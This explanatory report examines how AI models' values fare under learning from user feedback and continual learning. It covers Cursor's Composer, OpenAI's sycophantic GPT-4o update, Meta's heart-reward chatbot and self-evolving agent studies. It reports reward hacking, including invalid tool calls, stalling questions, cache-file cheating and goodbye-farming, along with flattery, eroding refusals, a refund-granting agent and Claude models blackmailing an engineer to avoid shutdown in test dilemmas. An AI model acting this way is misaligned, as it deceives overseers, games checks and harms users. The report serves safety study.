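The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. Tab mostly learned to withhold suggestions that people would have rejected. This is knowledge of what programmers want, and it would be hard to get from text. But Cursor, not its users, chose the 25% threshold, and in doing so decided that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. The reward Cursor actually used is more complicated, but somebody still has to make that kind of choice.

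In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the same approach for Composer, a much larger model that edits files and runs commands on request. Each cycle works like this:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Its software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
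4. The new version takes a set of automated tests, including Cursor's own benchmark.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases it.

Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor updates the model while customers are using it. Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give some users the new version while others keep the old one. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

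The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If 80% of edits stayed in place before and the change is relative, about 82% would stay now. The shorter delay might explain some of the drop in complaints.

Most of Composer's ability did not come from live training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano explains why live training can't replace simulated training. People won't use a bad model, so the model has to be good before it can get feedback. A simulation can also run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, whereas a real user provides only one attempt. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, calls live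 training the cherry on top.

The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reported that SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported in November that the product is now called Grok Build. The details here describe Cursor's training before the purchase.

### Broken tool calls and convenient questions

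Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One involved the tool calls it writes to read files or run commands, which have to be in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so Composer learned to write an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

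The second hack was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions. Without a fix, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

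The simplified Tab reward suggests how this could happen. It gives 0 for doing nothing, which makes sense for autocomplete because nobody has asked for a suggestion. A Composer user has asked for an edit, so an unnecessary question wastes their time, and Composer's reward apparently didn't penalize that enough.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is a bigger risk with real users but that a model is less likely to get away with it. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument has some merit. Cassano says that models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. A trick that exploits a flaw in the simulation won't help a real user, who may well complain.

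But neither of Cursor's examples fits the argument very well. Both hacks worked because the users' annoyance didn't affect the score. The broken calls never reached the training data, and the questions left users with no bad edit to undo. Cursor found the second hack by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and developers can monitor simulations too. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a later version cheated on simulated tasks where it had to rebuild deleted features. In one case, it recovered the missing information from a leftover cache file. Cursor's monitoring tools found this as well.

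Users can also report only what they notice. A programmer will notice an agent that keeps asking questions, but may miss a security flaw in code that runs. If she keeps the flawed edit, the reward counts it as a success. Jackson and colleagues are right that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, but both hacks happened because the reward didn't capture that.

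Cursor is reporting on its own product, so it has an interest in the method looking good. Disclosing the two hacks voluntarily makes its account more credible, but outsiders can't tell how many others it missed.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about 24 hours.

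This case was an ordinary batch update, though people sometimes cite it as a warning about AI systems that learn continuously. OpenAI trained on feedback it had already collected, tested the result and released a model with fixed weights. As Interconnects points out, the update was a new set of weights. Users' clicks that weekend did not change those weights, so the case is evidence about user feedback as a training signal, not about live updating.

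OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals that measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, and in line with the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes related to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

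A made-up example shows how this can happen even if the main signal works as well as ever. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply to the café plan one point below a candid one, while the thumbs signal scores it two points above. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, flattery has a disadvantage:

$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 2 = -0.7$$

If its share falls to 60%, flattery has an advantage:

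$$0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 2 = +0.2$$

OpenAI hasn't published its weights and says only that each change may have played a part. It didn't report results for a version that left out only users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

The update passed most of its tests, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The offline tests, which use a fixed set of prompts, covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results were generally good. The A/B tests also went well. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used the product. OpenAI had trained the update on largely the same kind of user reaction, so the A/B tests were bound to miss any flaw that users liked.

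Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said that the engineers had made many candidate versions and that one, known internally as HH, did best in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's expert testers are experienced designers who know the company's principles well and spend time talking with each new model. Some of them said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

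We can't conclude from one case that expert judgement is better than user data, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. But the testers did have the advantage of comparing the model with a standard that didn't depend on whether they enjoyed the conversation.

User feedback also helped to end the episode. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. People at the company could interpret this feedback and decide what to do, whereas the training process had only optimized the model to get more clicks.

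### What OpenAI did about the thumbs

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August, it said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measuring usefulness over the long term. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

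Long-term measures are an improvement if they record how things turned out, but tracking whether people return doesn't do that. The woman with the café plan might come back every day to an assistant that praises her idea. If the employees' account is right, the HH version also did well on daily returns, so this measure would have favoured it.

The more convincing change was to train against sycophancy directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations like those on ChatGPT and using the score as a reward. On an offline test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

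Some of that improvement may be specific to OpenAI's definition of sycophancy, especially if similar graders produced both the rewards and the test results. More importantly, OpenAI trained the model on realistic conversations but didn't use users' approval to judge which replies were good. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, from October 2025, describes a similar approach for users in distress. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and reports 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

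OpenAI does let one part of the product learn continuously from use. GPT-5 launched with a router that decides whether a quick model or a slower reasoning model answers a question. According to the system card, OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models, which answers they prefer and how often the answers are correct. This can teach the router when people want a more careful answer, but it doesn't change what either model has learned about values.

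### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more informative experiment at Meta, which used the heart emoji that people could leave on the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Only about one reply in a thousand got a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because they were the best predictor of whether new users would still be active in their second week, ahead of thumbs-up clicks.

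The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart from a user, using a million examples, 100,000 of which had one. Its scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot, on a fixed set of prompts, had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that those versions had produced in A/B tests. This is value knowledge in the narrowest sense, because the reward model could predict what users would approve of. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

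The researchers then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on paid annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight given to the heart reward. Like the GPT-4o update, this was batch training. The copies were already fixed when Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three, and each copy received at least a million prompts.

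| | No heart reward | Moderate (weight 0.1) | Aggressive (weight 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to risky prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive copy's gain in hearts is well established but small in absolute terms, at about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The moderate copy's gain is much less certain. The paper's 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 19%, and it treats every prompt as independent. Since one user can send many prompts, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

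Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate copy and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages are a poor way to express it, because only differences between these scores have a meaning. Putting the average difference of 0.25 into the formula for raters' preferences gives

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.56$$

An annotator would prefer the copy with no heart reward to the aggressive copy roughly 56% of the time, and to the moderate copy about 52% of the time. Many companies would accept the moderate copy's slight disadvantage in return for happier users.

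Most of the change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but weren't any longer. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Many of these people may have needed a warmer reply, and the annotators' helpfulness ratings might not reflect that. But it's impossible to tell from a heart whether a reply met that need or was merely pleasant.

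The models' goodbyes are the clearest example of reward hacking. People often left a heart at the end of a good conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In most cases the goodbye probably wasn't the reason for the heart, but training doesn't distinguish correlation from cause, so the models said goodbye more often. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive copy said goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding expected hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, which would probably stop the silliest goodbyes but wouldn't help with a flaw that the annotators also liked.

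### Speed, visibility and checking

The cases differ in ways that affect how much the feedback can teach.

| | Cursor's Composer | OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Meta's heart reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon feedback arrives | Within about an hour of an edit | Often straight after a reply | Often at the end of a chat |
| Whether the user can see the outcome | Often, because code runs or fails | Rarely, when the reply is personal advice | Rarely, in emotional conversations |
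| Who checks an update | Automated tests before release, with monitoring | Automated tests, expert testers and a trial on users | Reward models, a trial on users and researchers reading replies |
| Whether success can be measured apart from approval | Largely, by testing the code | For mathematics and code, but hardly for advice | Partly, though the helpfulness score reflects other people's approval |

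Fast feedback is most useful when the outcome also comes quickly. A programmer can discover within an hour that her program crashes, but a café takes much longer to fail. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on Composer to become rarer but more informative as it takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work. The equivalent for personal advice would be to ask people months later how things turned out.

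Frequent updates also make human checking harder. Between the release of GPT-4o on Friday and the start of the rollback on Monday, a model on Cursor's five-hour cycle could have gone through about a dozen versions, too many for expert testers to spend much time with each. Automated tests can keep up, but OpenAI's had missed the problem. Frequent small updates may be easier to reverse, though, and a company that monitors the right thing could stop a bad trend early, as Cursor did with the clarifying questions. But Cursor could count edits, and it would be much harder for a company to count the times its model should have mentioned somebody's pension and didn't.

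### What the control groups were for

All three companies compared versions on real users, so they had control groups for users' reactions. Without a control group, a rise in approval would be hard to interpret. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 users like flattery and approve of its replies, while the other 40 don't. If 20 of those 40 stop using it, approval rises from 60% to 75% although the model hasn't changed. Randomly assigning users to versions over a short period mostly avoids this problem, which is why Meta's result on hearts is credible.

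None of the companies ran a controlled test of whether learning from users changed a model's grasp of values, which would take something like the three-copy comparison described at the start of this report. Meta's copy trained without the heart reward is the closest match to the third copy, which gets extra training but no reactions. Comparing it with the copy trained on hearts suggests that the heart reward made the model's manner friendlier but the model somewhat less helpful. Cursor and OpenAI published no comparison as clean as Meta's, so their reports can't separate the effects of learning from users from those of other changes.

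Existing product data could answer some of these questions. For instance, both of Meta's heart-trained copies ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the copy without the heart reward. Many of the missing questions were probably empty, such as "How can I help you further?", but some may have been substantive, such as "Does your father know?" Han and colleagues counted the questions but didn't separate the empty ones from the substantive ones.

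## Studies of how values hold up or change under continual learning

The strongest reason for a model to keep learning is that people's values keep changing after its training text ends. This reason is weaker if values change slowly, and everyday norms seem to change slowly enough for ordinary retraining to keep up. In experiments, systems that keep learning have often behaved worse, in ways nobody intended.

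### How fast everyday norms change

Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants used a six-point scale to rate how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting or crying, were in 10 situations, such as a funeral or a job interview, which gave 150 norms. An earlier study had asked about 12 of these behaviours in 2000–2003, so the researchers could compare answers two decades apart in 22 societies.

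| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

Overall, norms became more permissive by only about 0.03 points, but they became stricter for behaviours people consider inconsiderate or vulgar. The researchers had predicted the opposite for vulgar behaviour, and they suggest that people may now see it as offending others.

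Norms also differ between societies, and are more permissive where people value care, fairness and liberty more than loyalty, authority and purity. But people in different societies mostly agree on which behaviours are worse than others, and norms vary far more between situations than between societies.

A model with old information about these norms would still do fairly well. The average behaviour's rating moved by about 0.2 points in 20 years, or roughly 0.4 points on the 0–9 scale that Strimling and colleagues used. GPT-4.5's typical error on that scale was 0.68. The comparison is rough, because averaging over situations hides some of the change, but it suggests that a typical norm changes over two decades by no more than a good model's usual error. The rating for crying changed more, by about one point on the 0–9 scale.

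The samples were mostly young and not representative, and two surveys can't show whether a norm changed gradually or all at once. Opinions on contested moral questions can also change much faster than rules about headphones. Gallup found that Americans' support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% by the early 2020s.

### Whether new text would be enough

Even the change in views on marriage took decades, and people wrote about it constantly, so regularly retraining a model on recent writing and surveys could have kept it up to date without data from its own users.

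Sudden changes in norms are harder to handle. In early 2020, shaking hands at a job interview went from polite to reckless within weeks. A model whose training ended in 2019 would have given bad advice, but a news article in its context window could have corrected it. Learning from users has a clearer advantage for unpublished norms, such as what one family expects of its children.

But training on new text can also change a model's values unintentionally. *VISA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on factual material just to teach it facts sharply shifted its measured values. So a developer who updates a model with newspapers can't assume that its values will otherwise stay the same.

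### How a model can forget its values

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network stores different things in the same weights. Training on a new example adjusts whichever weights reduce the error on that example, including many that also support older abilities. The error on the new example doesn't measure the damage to those abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that safety training has no special protection from forgetting, because it changes the same weights as other training.

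Stephanie Chan's keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, describes forgetting as less of a problem than it used to be. Large models have more capacity, so new learning interferes less with old. Developers can also mix old data into the new training, or freeze most of the weights and train a small set of additional ones. But Chan cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. She also describes how Jack Morris turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b back into something like a base model by training it on a small collection of web text.

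Forgotten values may also be harder to notice than forgotten skills. Programs fail when a model forgets how to write Python, but a user planning a café still gets a fluent, friendly reply from a model that has stopped asking whose savings are in the spreadsheet.

### Teaching one set of preferences after another

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this kind of forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on six collections of preferences, one after another, covering instruction-following, helpfulness, avoiding harm and truthfulness. Each collection contains pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected.

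Their method builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. It calculates a margin $r$, which is positive if training has moved the model towards the preferred response relative to the rejected one. With $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$, the standard method minimises $-\log \sigma(r)$ for every pair. LifeAlign works as follows:

1. It mixes the new pairs with a store of old ones. After each collection, it adds a random 20% of that collection's pairs to the store, and drops the oldest pairs if the store is full.
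2. It concentrates on pairs that the model hasn't yet learned, by minimising
$$-(1-\sigma(r))^2 \log \sigma(r)$$
The extra factor is 0.78 at $r = -2$ but only 0.014 at $r = 2$, so pairs the model has already learned have little effect.
3. It simplifies the resulting change in the weights. It breaks the change into components, keeps the largest ones that together account for 90% of its squared size, and discards the rest as noise.
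4. It compares the simplified change with the changes from earlier collections. It halves the part that lies along directions those changes used, $\Delta_{\text{overlap}}$, and keeps the remainder, $\Delta_{\text{new}}$, in full:
$$\Delta_{\text{final}} = \Delta_{\text{new}} + 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overlap}}$$
5. It adds the result to the model's weights and saves it for later comparisons.

The researchers compared LifeAlign with seven other methods, using another language model to score the responses. The last column below is the average change in score on the first five collections, from just after the model learned each one to the end of training.

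| Method | How it protects earlier learning | Final score | Change on earlier collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | It doesn't | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| ER | Replays old examples | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| GEM | Avoids updates that would hurt performance on stored examples | 45.2 | −10.5 |
| EWC | Resists changing weights that mattered before | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| O-LoRA | Keeps each collection's changes in separate directions | 48.7 | −18.3 |
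| L2P | Learns short prompts instead of changing the model | 34.0 | +3.3 |
| CPPO | Gives examples different weights for learning and retention | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| LifeAlign | The five steps above | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Training on all six at once | Nothing to protect | 57.0 | – |

LifeAlign did about as well as a model trained on all six collections together. Most of the gain came from how it edits the weight changes. Adding steps 3 to 5 to simple replay raised the final score from 49.1 to 55.6, while adding only step 2 raised it to 51.8. The method also beat replay and CPPO on final score with two other small models, although one of them, Mistral, still lost 1.7 points on earlier collections.

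This is encouraging evidence that engineering can solve forgetting, at least for small models and six fixed datasets. It is weaker evidence about changing values. In step 4, Li and colleagues treat any overlap with earlier changes as conflict, but a new change can overlap with an old one because the two agree. More importantly, none of the datasets recorded people changing their minds. If a model rightly dropped an outdated norm, the last column of the table would show this as forgetting. Someone would still have to decide which parts of what a model has learned should be protected.

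### Agents that learn from their own work

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by browsing websites or running code. Some agents improve with practice by saving notes on what worked, writing new tools, or training on tasks they invent. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether this kind of practice makes agents less safe.

In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote up the strategies it had used. When the researchers put those strategies in its context window, it refused far fewer requests for malicious code, although its weights hadn't changed. In another experiment, software searched for the sequence of steps that gave the best results on programming problems. The winning sequence made three attempts and combined them, but the combining step favoured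 detailed answers, even to harmful requests.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at memory. Seven models saved notes from harmless tasks only, then received harmful requests. In all 21 comparisons across three sets of tests, the models became more likely to carry out the harmful requests.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 sequences, each with five ordinary personal-assistant tasks followed by five safety tests. One copy of each agent could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools during the ordinary tasks, and the other couldn't.

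| Experiment | What the agent practised | What the researchers measured | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, saved strategies | Fixing software | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues, sequence of steps | Programming problems | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Harmless web tasks | Harmful browser requests carried out | 37% | 50% |
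| Zhao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmless web tasks | Harmful browser requests carried out | 17% | 23% |
| Das and colleagues, three models | Personal-assistant tasks | Failures on safety tests | 24% | 32% |

The last row counts every version of a test that the search procedure in *SEABench* tried. Agents that could change failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, and their unchanging copies failed 833 of 3,435. The paper's headline result is that the agents that could change failed 316 of 720 tests while their copies failed none. That comparison is misleading as an estimate of how often practice does harm, because the search looked for exactly this pattern. The figures in the table also come from a search for failures, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

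Longer prompts don't explain the results. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful browser requests, almost the same share as before practice. Retrieving more notes made agents less safe, even though each note was harmless.

This is probably because notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done but not when to stop. Suppose an assistant helps with a hundred sound business plans and saves the lesson "go straight to the funding schedule". The lesson is useful, but it could lead the assistant to overlook the father's savings.

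Some of the change, however, is in competence rather than values, since an agent can also fail to do harm because it is incompetent. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which notes had made Claude Sonnet 4.5 unsafe in a simulated household, and found that in 39% of them the notes had mainly fixed the format of its output. The agent had apparently been willing to follow the harmful instruction before, but had failed to carry it out.

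The same researchers also tried adding notes about harmful requests that an agent had refused. These notes made agents safer but also led them to refuse more harmless requests, just as notes about acting had led them to act more. Moral competence would require knowing which requests to refuse, and agents learned little about this from either kind of note.

### One good rating

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its conduct was stable until about round 60, after which its safety collapsed. Logs from that point showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The agent had correctly learned what its customers reward, but at the expense of the business it worked for.

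In 40 other cases, the researchers wrote the agents' records of past experience themselves. In one medical case, the record showed that calm reassurance had earned good feedback, and the agent then told a patient who had been shot to try deep breathing. Across seven models, agents behaved badly in about 72% of these cases on average, but never did so without the records. Because the records were designed to mislead, the result shows how strongly a bad record can influence an agent, but not how often such a record would develop.

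Telling agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions reduced the rate to 51%. The same instruction raised the coding agent's refusals from 54% to 67%, still well below the original 99%. The weights hadn't changed in these experiments, so an operator could also delete the notes. Recovery was harder after changes to the weights. When models trained on coding tasks they had invented, their safety declined gradually. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its original level.

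### How values could drift

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, proposes three ways a model's values might change after release.

The most straightforward way continual learning could change a model's values is through training environments that nobody chose for the values they teach. A developer can remove training tasks that reward dishonesty before release, but a model that keeps learning after release would learn from whatever job it has. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about how they spend their time.

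A model might also reorganize its values by reflecting on them. The essay borrows a definition from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, as when a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions becomes a utilitarian. A conflict between goals, an unfamiliar situation or a philosophical argument could start the process. For instance, an assistant's goal of supporting the café owner may conflict with its goal of protecting her father. If the assistant decides that respecting the user's choices always comes first, it could apply that conclusion to other users if it keeps learning, whereas a model without memory would lose it when the conversation ends.

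Finally, values could spread between copies of a model through shared memory or shared weight updates. The essay argues that some values are especially likely to spread, because a copy that aims to influence the future has a reason to pass its values on.

| Proposed mechanism | What researchers have observed | What remains a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments that nobody selected | Agents in experiments became less safe after ordinary tasks | Large changes in the values of a widely used model |
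| Reflection that reorganizes values | People do this; the essay reports no case in a deployed model | Lasting changes in a model's main goals |
| Spread between copies | Chatbot personas persuaded users to post text that brings out the same persona in other chats | Direct spread through shared memory or weights |

The evidence for the first mechanism is good, and Cursor's needless clarifying questions are a mild example of it in a real product. The argument about reflection is plausible but much more speculative. People who reflect on their values often end up with better ones, and the essay accepts that some reorganization of values will be desirable. The essay also argues that all these risks are worse when updates are unlimited and nobody can read them.

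Continual learning also has benefits for a model's values. If a model handles a new situation badly, its developer could retrain it quickly, which might fix the problem more thoroughly than adding a line to its standing instructions. Memories written in plain language would let people see what a model has concluded. A model that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, if it is honest. According to the essay, however, a technique that teaches new skills well may not correct values as well.

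### When a model learns from people it has influenced

Learning from people works best if their views are independent evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that they won't be, because a model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to other people, and then learns from those people in turn. In the example of Bob, a system could change one person's preferences, but this loop could affect a whole population without anyone intending it.

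In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, one AI system and $N-1$ people all try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, everybody makes a new, imperfect measurement. The people tell the AI system what they believe and how sure they are, and it combines their answers and reports back. The AI system weights each person's stated confidence by $\lambda_1$, and each person weights the AI system's by $\lambda_2$.

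The trouble is that people treat the AI system's answer as independent evidence when it partly reflects their own earlier answers. They count the same evidence twice, then pass the inflated confidence back. Each round trip multiplies the echo by

$$g = (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If $g$ is 0.9, the echoes of a single measurement fade and add up to at most ten times its original weight, so new measurements eventually correct any early error. If $g$ is 1.1, an echo is about 117 times as strong after 50 round trips, and new evidence accumulates too slowly to outweigh the growing echoes. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth when $g$ is at most 1, and that they almost surely don't when it is greater than 1.

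With 100 people, weights of 0.1 in each direction are enough to reach the threshold. The weights probably shrink as the group grows, so a product with hundreds of millions of users would not necessarily reach it more easily. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. The result also depends on people never realising that the AI system has learned from them. The unknown number has a correct value, but many questions about human values may have no correct answer. For those questions, the concern is that people lose alternatives they might have come to prefer.

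The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano playing people, who discussed topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's views. In one run, the group began split into two camps but almost agreed after 200 rounds. This isn't very surprising, since the simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority. Language models may also be poor stand-ins for a varied population. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found that few simulated people changed their values much over repeated conversations, but the overall spread of values still became distorted, with many moderate profiles moving towards one end.

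The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. In other cases, variety increased over time. The drops are consistent with the hypothesis, but a new version can also change who uses a product and what they use it for. Users' messages could also become less varied without a similar change in their values.

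A company that collects feedback for a year and then retrains its model creates the same loop as one that updates its model live, because it is also learning from people the model has influenced. Faster updates would mainly shorten each cycle. Retraining on public writing would have the same problem once many of the writers use the same assistants. A developer could reduce the problem by giving extra weight to people the model hasn't influenced, who in the café case might include the father.

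### Which training carries over

If a model is going to keep learning, its developers need to give it values that hold up in situations they didn't foresee. The best evidence on how to do this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The Anthropic researchers were trying to fix a problem in older Claude models, which sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

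Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the tests, in which the AI behaved well, reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such responses reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers then tried training data that was less like the test. In this data, a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gave a careful answer in line with Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. This data worked as well as the larger set of AI dilemmas, with only one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a separate, broader assessment. The most important step in preparing the data was having Claude rewrite the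 answers to fit the written account more closely. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

| Training data | Bad behaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | About 1% |

In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, the result most relevant to continual learning. However, Anthropic had chosen that later training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would survive months of learning from whatever customers asked for and rewarded.

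Earlier teaching can also affect what a model learns from new experience. In a toy experiment, Anthropic gave two models different explanations for the same taste in cheese, one about affordability and the other about favouring America. Both models then trained on identical examples of cheese preferences, and each generalised to the value it had learned beforehand. What a model learns from users' feedback might also depend on earlier teaching. If users reward two models for questioning a café plan, one might learn to protect people who could lose money, while the other might learn only that these users like criticism.

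These results don't show that developers can now reliably give a model lasting values. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases like those in a test can stop bad behaviour in that test without improving the model's conduct elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas resembling the test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

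### Why test results expire

A test of a frozen model is already limited, because nobody can test every situation. But at least the model that passed is the one people use. If the model keeps learning, each update could introduce a fault that wasn't there during the test. Suppose that each update had only a one in a thousand chance of doing so, independently of the others. A model that updated every five hours would go through 1,752 updates in a year, and the chance of at least one fault would be

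$$1 - 0.999^{1752} \approx 83\%$$

Testing before every update, as Cursor does, helps with faults the tests can detect. But thorough safety testing takes too many resources to repeat every few hours, and *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that a model may adapt to tests it meets repeatedly. Its results would then improve without the model becoming safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from the version evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it goes further. Nobody yet has a good way to set that limit for values, where a small change in the weights could matter more than a large one.

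Memory creates a similar problem even if the weights stay fixed. Evaluators can give a model a made-up history, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that months of real work, in which one event leads to another, are hard to imitate. A test with an empty memory would have missed what the customer-service agent had learned about refunds.

A test with a fixed list of correct answers becomes outdated when norms change. Checks that change only an irrelevant detail, such as the woman's tone in the café case, don't have this problem, and Chan suggests trying them on models that keep learning. Traffic laws may be different in 2030, for example, but a self-driving car should still obey them equally by day and by night. Testers could keep using such checks as norms change, but they would have to repeat them after each update, because a model that passes once may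 not keep passing. The customer-service agent, for example, was still behaving well at round 50.
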